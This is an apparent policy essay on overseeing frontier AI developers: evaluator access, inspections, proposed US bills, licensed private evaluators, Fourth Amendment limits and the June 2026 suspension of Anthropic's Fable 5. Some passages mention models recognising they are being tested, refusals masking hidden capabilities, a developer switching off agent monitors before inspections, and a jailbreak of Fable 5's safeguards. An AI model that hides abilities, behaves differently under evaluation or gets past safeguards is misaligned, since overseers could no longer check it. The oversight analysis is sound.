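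| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | Harmful answers, weak safeguards | Abilities that the model hides or refuses to show |
| The model's internals | Suppressed abilities, signs that the model recognises a test | How the company uses the model |
| Records and people | Broken commitments, unreported incidents, risky internal use | Anything that nobody recorded or will admit |

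Casper and colleagues think questions alone cannot support a rigorous audit, in part because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. A model that refuses every question about making a nerve agent may lack the information, or it may have the information and have been trained to refuse. An evaluator who can only ask questions may never find out which. One with access to the model's internals can briefly retrain it to stop refusing, then ask again. If the answers are now correct, a thief who stole the weights could get them the same way.

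*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, on the grounds that it produces evidence about the specific system under audit, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than stronger access. The paper also describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That claim is harder to accept now that some models can detect when they are being tested. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since this one leaves open when an auditor needs more than the minimum.

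A company can give evaluators white-box access without handing over a copy of the model. Evaluators can run their tests on the company's own machines, either through software that never releases the weights or in a secure room on the premises.

The best recent evidence for giving evaluators access to company records comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's account of the danger that AI systems doing AI research would improve too fast for people to control. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Whether they had depends on how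 much the models speed up work inside the company, which nobody could have determined just by questioning the models.

Evaluators now ask for more access than Casper and colleagues' categories cover. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for the same access as a company's highly privileged employees have, including to internal tools, offices and candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but not to customers' sensitive data. More than 100 people signed it in September 2026, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The EU's AI Act provides for narrower access, allowing the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, in order to evaluate it.

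### Announced visits, inspection on demand and permanent presence

Announced visits are the cheapest form of inspection. The company can have the right engineers and documents ready, which helps with complicated subjects such as how it protects its model weights. But it can also hide problems before the inspectors arrive. For example, a developer that had been running agents without a monitor could switch the monitor back on.

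How much inspection on demand helps depends on how often inspectors come. Suppose a developer turns off a monitoring system on ten days in a year. An inspector who visits on four random days has about an 11 per cent chance of being there on a day when the system is off. With 24 random visits, the chance is about even. A permanent team would be there on all ten days, though it would still have to notice that the system was off.

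Good logs let an inspector who arrives in December see what happened in March. Surprise inspections may therefore work better at a software company than at a slaughterhouse, where the evidence is gone by the evening. For this to work, the law would have to require developers to keep detailed logs that their own staff can't edit or delete.

Stationing evaluators at a company permanently is most useful for understanding how it works. They learn what a normal week looks like, hear about a training run before it starts and know which engineer to ask. They are also there if the developer starts using a new model internally within days of finishing it, when a quarterly visit might still be two months away. But a permanent team needs far more people than periodic visits do, and its members may grow close to the company's staff.

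The Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023 was closest to occasional inspection. Its oversight body could have audited companies that applied for a licence, but the one-page outline didn't specify how much notice the companies would get or what auditors could see.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the legal scholar Peter Wills argues for more continuous oversight. Under the approach he describes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, public servants would begin with regular reports from developers, then ask for more information about anything that worried them. They could sit in on internal meetings, interview employees at every level and review new products before launch.

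Wills argues that this approach suits AI because the most serious risks are still speculative. Officials could learn about the companies now and postpone detailed rules until they had evidence of what the rules should be. They would also hear about new abilities that developers had not yet announced. But companies may not know what will satisfy a supervisor, and Wills accepts that officials could use their discretion arbitrarily or too vigorously.

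ARI proposes that the government examine each covered developer from the start, to confirm that the company follows its safety framework and that the framework is good enough. The second check takes more skill because the examiner has to judge the science as well as the paperwork.

### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

Under the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, government evaluators would test models before a developer deployed them internally or externally, according to Hashim and colleagues. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would instead rely on private evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch.

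Testing before internal use is the bill's most important choice about timing. If evaluators saw a model only just before its public release, it might already have spent weeks writing the company's software and helping to design its successor. But testing before internal use would also involve officials in the company's daily work. Developers produce many experimental versions of a model, and if each one needed a full test before an engineer could use it, research could move only as fast as the evaluators. The practical answer is to test a new model thoroughly and check later versions for large changes.

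The evaluators would need to see much more than the models. The bill would let CAISI require a developer to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Checking capability growth would require training records and test scores over time, and checking oversight would require logs of what the company's agents do and interviews with the people supposed to be watching them. The November announcement from the Office of Sara Jacobs is less specific, with Maloy promising "an outside set of eyes". Unless the final law lists what evaluators may see, they and the company's lawyers will probably argue over each request.

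Even if Trump signed the bill in March 2027, its 18-month delay means that evaluators would probably not start work inside companies until about September 2028. Congress could shorten the wait by giving officials access to models and records immediately and delaying only the safety standards.

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a private version. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study how it trained its models as well as the results. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation, separate from testing and auditing. The separation makes sense because evaluators working inside a company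 may notice problems that an auditor's set list of questions doesn't cover.

In September, Senator Schiff called truly independent monitors inside AI companies "one of the most promising suggestions" and wanted a law to require them at every company, not only those that agreed to them. The private verifiers in his MONITOR Act could also work on company premises, but the government would not employ them.

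### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic began giving independent evaluators access before any law required it to. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, it announced access for METR and said it was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what it knows itself.

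Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The company encourages employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

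The first results, which appeared three weeks later, show how much a short list of categories can cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The researchers could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

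That is a legitimate reason, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible meanings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it. Other experts' opinions would have helped most in these cases.

Government evaluators could share their findings more easily than private ones. They could show the full evidence to the officials deciding what to do and publish a shorter version for everyone else. Congress could get some of the same benefit by giving private evaluators a right to send unredacted findings to the agency.

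In September, the blogger Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too close to the company, had too few staff and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's willingness to contradict the company on its early-warning threshold is some evidence of independence. But the point about authority still holds, because no law stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

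The White House accord that six companies signed in September doesn't change this. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it extended the programme to every plant after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. It has usually kept at least two inspectors at each site. They work for the government and live near the plant, but can't stay at the same plant for more than seven years.

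A resident inspector might start the day in the control room, reading the overnight logs and asking operators about anything odd. After the plant's morning meeting, the inspector might choose one safety system, such as a backup pump, and check that the valves are in the right position and that workers have done the maintenance they recorded. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine subjects such as radiation protection and security. Inspectors grade most problems by their effect on safety, and a plant with worse grades gets more inspections. Inspectors don't operate the plant. If they see something dangerous, they tell the plant's managers and their own superiors at the NRC, who can issue orders.

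NRC regulations require a nuclear plant's owner to give inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

Much of this would apply to an AI company. Evaluators would need a desk, accounts on the internal systems and specialists to call on. A company can see which files each user opens, so a law could extend the ban on warnings by forbidding the company to tell engineers which logs an evaluator had been reading.

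The standard that inspectors apply is harder to copy. A nuclear plant's licence sets limits on pressures, temperatures and how long a safety pump may be out of service, so an inspector can check readings against those limits. AI has few such limits. A developer may also alter its models and safeguards every week, whereas a plant changes slowly. And an evaluator in San Francisco may have to follow a model running in Texas, so access to the developer's systems matters more than being able to see the equipment.

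Bank supervision, the precedent that both Amodei and Wills use, is closer in some ways. Examiners can't check every loan at a large bank, so they judge whether managers understand the risks they are taking and whether internal controls would catch a mistake. An evaluator at a company with thousands of agents at work would have to do roughly the same. But bank examiners can draw on capital rules and decades of experience with bank failures, while AI evaluators would have to develop much of their judgement on the job.

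### What the Fourth Amendment requires

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court applies it to businesses as well as homes. The constitutional question arises when a company refuses to admit evaluators, because a company that invites them in has consented.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court agreed with the owner, even though a statute authorised the inspection, but it made warrants easy to get. An agency doesn't have to suspect a violation if it can show a judge that it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as inspecting every large AI developer twice a year. The judge can approve the warrant without notifying the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

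The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless search of a Brooklyn junkyard under a law aimed at car theft. Such a law must meet three conditions: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice of what to expect and limiting when, where and what officials may search.

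*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggested that the exception is narrow. A city ordinance let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand and made refusal a crime. The Court struck it down because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The Court also declined to treat hotels as closely regulated, and said it had put only four industries in that group: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

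AI development would probably not qualify as a closely regulated industry today, because so few federal rules apply to it. Its newness alone would not rule it out. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court said it would be absurd to consider only how long an industry had been regulated, since that would exclude new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power. A detailed federal statute might therefore bring frontier AI into the category, but Congress would be taking a risk if the whole inspection system depended on that classification.

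A safer statute would work even if the courts decided that the exception didn't apply. It would name the companies, systems and records that inspectors could examine, and set a regular schedule or a neutral way of choosing whom to visit. If a company refused entry, inspectors would ask a judge for an order rather than force their way in. The judge would have to decide within a day or two, and the company could not delete or alter anything in the meantime. Under *Patel*, police may similarly guard a hotel's records while a court considers the owner's objection. The Mine Act, which the Court upheld in *Dewey*, also had the government seek a court order if a mine owner refused entry.

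The same reasoning applies to demands for documents. The Risk Evaluation Act would fine a developer $1 million a day for withholding its code. Such a law is easier to defend if the developer can challenge the demand before the fines begin. The statute should also bar evaluators from reading customers' private conversations with a model without a specific reason, because customers have their own privacy interests.

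Wills proposes that Congress prohibit training above a computing threshold unless the developer accepts supervision, including access for inspectors. Nuclear operators similarly accept inspectors as a condition of their licences. This would strengthen the agency's position, but courts limit the government's power to make people give up constitutional rights in return for permission, so Congress would still need to tie the access closely to the danger.

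Stationing evaluators permanently inside a company raises a question about property rights as well as privacy. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California could not give union organisers a right to enter farms without compensating the owners. It also said that government health and safety inspections would generally not require compensation, and cited nuclear inspections as an example. Resident government evaluators would fit that description fairly well. The law is less clear about private evaluators whom a company is required to admit.

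### Leaks, scarce staff and false reassurance

Wills lists espionage among the drawbacks of supervision, since every evaluator is one more person whom a foreign spy can bribe, threaten or hack. The added risk inside one company seems small, because six evaluators using company laptops would add little to a large staff who already have access. The agency's own files would be a bigger target, but it could limit what they contain by leaving the detailed evidence on the companies' systems and taking only what officials need for a decision.

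Developers may worry more about rivals than about spies. An evaluator who spends a year at Google and then joins OpenAI will remember how Google trains its models, even without taking any files. One advantage of using government staff is that federal employees already commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets. Congress could also bar evaluators from working for a competitor for a year or two after they leave, but that would make a job that is already hard to fill less attractive.

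Staffing depends on how large a presence Congress wants at each company. A team of six at each of ten large developers would take 60 people, about as many as CAISI's present budget could employ. Two at each, as at a nuclear plant, would take only 20, but two people could not cover biology, hacking, security and the company's own use of AI. Wills thinks the government can attract talented people by offering public service and real authority instead of matching industry pay. This will work for some, but it would work better with higher pay and a clear right to the access evaluators need, because good researchers are unlikely to stay if they spend most of the day waiting for permission.

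Gyges also warns that embedded evaluators who can't check a company may make the public think that someone is checking it, and suspects that the proposal is an attempt to avoid real oversight. The nuclear record shows that this danger can exist without bad faith. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over years while NRC inspectors were working at the site.

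The AI Evaluator Forum's letter answers part of this objection. Its signatories ask companies to use several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and to let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees. Evaluators would also describe what access they had, so that readers could judge how much to trust a favourable report. METR did this when it disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing from the published version. The signatories also want protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and they describe embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight. A company could meet all of these conditions and still ignore the evaluators' findings, unless an official had the power to make it respond.

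## Private evaluators licensed by the agency

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license private evaluators, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to examine the largest developers, and officials could act on their findings. The government would need fewer experts because it would have to judge a few IVOs rather than every model. But each developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it, which would give the IVO a reason to be lenient.

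### Regulatory markets

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Under their proposal, the government would choose the outcome and require companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator. The private regulators would devise the methods and compete for customers. Those that failed to deliver the outcome could lose their licences.

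Licensing private evaluators works best when officials can measure the outcome. With self-driving cars, they could count serious crashes per million miles and see which evaluator's clients did worst. But AI catastrophes should be so rare that a careless evaluator could have a perfect record for years.

### Getting and losing a licence

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an organisation applying to become an IVO would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, staff and subcontractors, how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

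The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This exception gives evaluators a good reason to put warnings in writing. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones harder to find.

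Losing the licence would be almost the only penalty for poor work. If a model assessed by an IVO caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines. Some protection is reasonable, because few insurers would cover a small evaluator against a billion-dollar disaster. But this clause also protects negligent evaluators, and Congress could have capped damages instead.

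### From hiring to referral

Only developers in the Act's top tier would need an IVO. They would have a year to hire one, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO that could take on a client. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework, management and safeguards were good enough, including for models the developer used only internally. A separate auditor would check once a year whether the developer followed its framework.

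The sponsors' summary from the Office of Lori Trahan promises IVOs access to unredacted material "at any time". The bill is a little weaker, requiring "timely access upon request" to records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the work, which leaves companies some room to dispute requests. A developer could also impose security rules narrowly designed to protect its secrets, but the IVO would have to describe any serious restriction in its report. A developer that wrongly refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day.

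The IVO would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the company could not press for changes to a bad report before officials saw it. Further deadlines would follow:

| Days after the report | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 14 | Developer tells the IVO how it will carry out the recommendations |
| 21 | IVO gives its opinion on whether those steps are adequate |
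| 30 | Developer sends the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted report |

If new information made an earlier favourable finding invalid, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. The 72 hours would start only once the IVO had made that determination, so an evaluator with alarming but inconclusive evidence could keep investigating without missing the deadline.

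For dangers that were serious but not imminent, the process could end without resolving the disagreement between developer and evaluator. A developer would have to explain how it would respond to the recommendations, but nothing in the section on IVOs clearly requires it to satisfy the evaluator. The government could fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, but would find it harder to act against one that followed a weak framework, provided the framework met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. ARI complained that the bill left decisions about releasing seriously threatening models to the developers. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the June draft was stronger because a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release.

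### What counts as acceptable

IVOs would have to judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose an evaluator expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe caused by the model would do $1 trillion in damage. If the chance of that catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. At 3 per cent, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. The threshold is 2 per cent, but nobody can currently measure such a probability accurately enough to tell whether a model is above or below it. Two competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

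Even if the numbers are right, a model with a 1.9 per cent chance of catastrophe would pass under this definition, and its developer would not have to add a $1 million safeguard that halved the risk. A better standard would also require any safeguard whose benefits clearly exceeded its cost. The bill also doesn't account for who gets the benefits, so a developer's customers could gain while strangers bore most of the risk.

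Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for setting a single public standard without writing a testing method into law. That flexibility is useful when methods change every few months. But a standard this vague leaves the most important judgement to the evaluator, so the evaluator's independence matters more.

### What the later bills change

According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act both keep IVOs. The revised FRONTIER Act would no longer override stronger state laws, which answers one of ARI's main objections to the July version. ARI had pointed out that it would have displaced state laws immediately, even though the private market meant to replace their protections would take years to set up.

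Schiff's MONITOR Act would give evaluators more power, because a developer would need official approval before releasing a model. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company could release a model while still arguing with its IVO, unless it was ordered to stop. Under an approval system, a bad assessment could keep the model off the market. This would largely stop developers from ignoring their evaluators, but a company with a finished model and a rival about to launch would also have much more to gain from a quick, lenient assessment. Officials would need to check some of the evaluators' work themselves before relying on it.

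### Government testers or private ones

The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators do the testing, but supporters of IVOs object that the government doesn't yet know how. The Washington Examiner piece argues that Congress should not simply fund CAISI to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet". On this view, competing evaluators are more likely to invent good tests.

Competition will improve tests only if customers want better tests. The Foundation for American Innovation expects developers to avoid IVOs with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. That is probably right, but developers may also avoid IVOs with a reputation for finding problems. The government would have to create demand for rigour by checking results and revoking the licences of IVOs that use obsolete methods. It would need its own technical experts to do this.

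Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in other industries in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). They recommended that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Their reasons included the scale of the risk, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of verifying AI companies' claims. They thought private evaluators under public oversight could be more efficient at auditing a company's management and security, and at running tests that only involve prompting a model.

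This division makes sense for frontier AI. Judging a model's advice on nuclear weapons is a job for the Energy Department's cleared scientists, while checking whether a company limits access to its model weights is closer to ordinary security auditing, which private firms do for many industries. The July FRONTIER Act would give both jobs to IVOs, although they could hire specialist subcontractors. Stein and colleagues estimated that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of employees, several times as many as CAISI's present budget could support.

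Political independence is another argument for private evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, will erode neutral oversight by government experts. This concern gains support from reports PBS News published in November that CAISSI staff answer informally to a White House office.

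Licensing private bodies only partly shields evaluators from political pressure. The president could not fire an IVO's employees, but could have the Commerce Secretary replace the Under Secretary who licenses it. An IVO that criticised a favoured company might then have its licence reviewed. The bill's list of grounds for revocation would help the IVO contest a revocation in court, but "obsolete" methods and lost "independence" are flexible enough grounds for a hostile official to exploit.

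### The developer chooses its examiner

An IVO would have very few possible clients. If five companies were in the top tier and an IVO worked for two of them, losing one could cost it half its income. That risk could make it cautious about criticizing clients, even without bribery. The bill forbids large developers from linking their annual auditor's pay to the audit's result, and forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other. It has no equivalent ban for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations.

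Those regulations would also have to deal with other services that an IVO sold to the developers it evaluated. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. An AI evaluator might similarly offer to improve a developer's safeguards and then have to judge its own advice.

Even if every evaluator is honest, a developer can benefit from shopping around. Suppose there are five IVOs, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing a particular dangerous model. A developer assigned one at random would have a 20 per cent chance of a wrong pass. If it could learn all five opinions before choosing, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the model would be about 67 per cent. In practice, a developer would know less in advance, but it could ask about each IVO's methods and read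 what that IVO had written about other companies.

The July bill has a useful safeguard against this. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier one. The bill doesn't require routine checks, but if officials regularly chose a few reports at random and had a different IVO repeat the work, an unusually lenient evaluator would risk being caught.

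### Too few evaluators

Few organisations can do this work, and the July bill might exclude some of them. The people who best understand frontier models have often worked at the companies that build them, and may still own shares or have close friends there. A strict reading of "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" could exclude many of these people, but a loose one would not keep evaluators independent. Letting IVOs subcontract would help, because a small group of biologists could contribute without becoming a full IVO.

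The timetable is also slow. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the Under Secretary then took six months to license the first IVO, developers could wait until February 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until August 2029. If the Under Secretary never licensed a suitable IVO, the hiring deadline would never start. The deadline could also start too soon for some top-tier developers, because licensing the first IVO would start it for all of them even if that IVO had room for only one client.

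The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence, so Congress would at least hear about a shortage of IVOs.

### Fixing the incentives

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers shop for a lenient evaluator | The evaluator may lack the right expertise |
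| Pooled funding | Evaluators fear losing a client's fees | Little effect if developers still choose |
| Ratings | Evaluators do careless work | Few reports to compare |
| Cooling-off periods | Evaluators hope for a job at the developer | Fewer people will take the work |
| Clearinghouse | Developers control both choice and payment | Companies may not join |

The best evidence for changing who chooses and pays evaluators comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, found that these auditors reported only 7 per cent of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

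For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment introduced these changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. An official can also repeat a pollution measurement more easily than a judgement about whether a model might escape control. But the gap between 7 and 59 per cent is a strong reason not to rely on evaluators' professional pride.

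Random assignment would need some adjustment for AI. An agency could choose randomly among the IVOs qualified to assess a developer and keep that IVO in place for two or three years, because a new team would need months to learn the company's systems.

Ratings would be less reliable. With five developers and two routine reports a year on each, three IVOs would produce only three or four reports apiece annually, too few to separate skill from luck. The agency would also have to do the rating itself, since developers might give the highest marks to the gentlest evaluators. Cooling-off periods have a precedent in American accounting law, which generally bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. A year seems about right for AI too. A five-year ban would do more to protect independence, but many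 good researchers would refuse to work as evaluators.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would combine several of these remedies. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, finance the system through industry fees and assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. The proposal draws partly on financial auditing, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that audit public companies.

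The fee structure would be opt-in, which would make the plan easier to start but let the most reluctant companies avoid it. Congress could fix this by requiring top-tier developers to use the clearinghouse. I'd combine assignment, fixed fees and random rechecks for the IVOs, and add ratings only once there were enough reports to make them meaningful.

### The White House deadline of 31 December

The White House has meanwhile asked companies to hire auditors, without a system for licensing them. On 3 December 2026, its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies that had signed the September accord. Each agreed to set up its own safety-monitoring team and bring in an outside auditor by 31 December, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

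By the same date, the companies are to announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They promised to have minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

The companies promised the White House that they would meet the deadline, but no law requires them to. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported in October that the task force had formally adopted its charter, but a charter cannot by itself impose duties on private companies. Semafor called the accord "nonbinding" in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Duball described it as part of a self-regulatory approach. The Federal Trade Commission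 might be able to sue a company for deception if it falsely told the public that it had hired an auditor, but that would punish the false statement rather than the missing audit.

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The commitments she lists also specify no standard for the auditors to apply and no official to receive their findings. Four weeks is very little time to find a qualified evaluator and agree on access to secret systems, so some companies will probably choose a firm they already work with. An auditor could start by checking whether a company follows its own safety framework, which requires less new science than deciding whether the framework is adequate. But the company could limit what the auditor sees, or replace the auditor after an unwelcome report, without breaking any federal AI law.

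## Orders to stop or restrict a model

No federal law is designed to let officials stop an AI model. But on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since proposed emergency powers written for AI. These proposals differ mainly in how dangerous a model must be before officials can act and whether officials need a judge's agreement.

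### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, blocks many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*.

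*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of what happened next. According to David Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after it refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official also told Axios the administration had tried to get the company to pause the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws.

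The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the danger. It covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

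Commerce has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips, because they take effect immediately and need no public consultation. Applying one to a chatbot was harder to justify, because a customer abroad receives only answers, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

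Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a similar problem when the user is a foreigner inside the United States. The rules treat giving that person controlled technology or source code as an export, but someone who chats with Fable sees neither its weights nor its code. Commerce could reply that a rival can use distillation, collecting millions of a model's answers to copy some of its abilities. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from the version of a program that runs on a computer, and the rules exclude that version.

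Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks export law might cover individual answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack. The case for banning all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers, which was the point in dispute. Even on this theory, the directive was very broad, since it treated a Canadian accountant the same as a Russian intelligence officer.

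A company has few ways to challenge such a letter, because export-control law exempts most decisions from ordinary judicial review. It usually has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that officials had exceeded their powers. The controls ended a week later.

### How the dispute ended

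On 26 June, Commerce let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by the company's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

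Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing for government testing. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the end of the controls to such commitments, according to DW. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick publicly described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The administration could treat the directive as a success, because a company that had reportedly refused a request was now cooperating closely.

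Anthropic concluded that the government had overreacted. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company argued that if officials recalled every model with a weakness like this, developers could hardly release anything.

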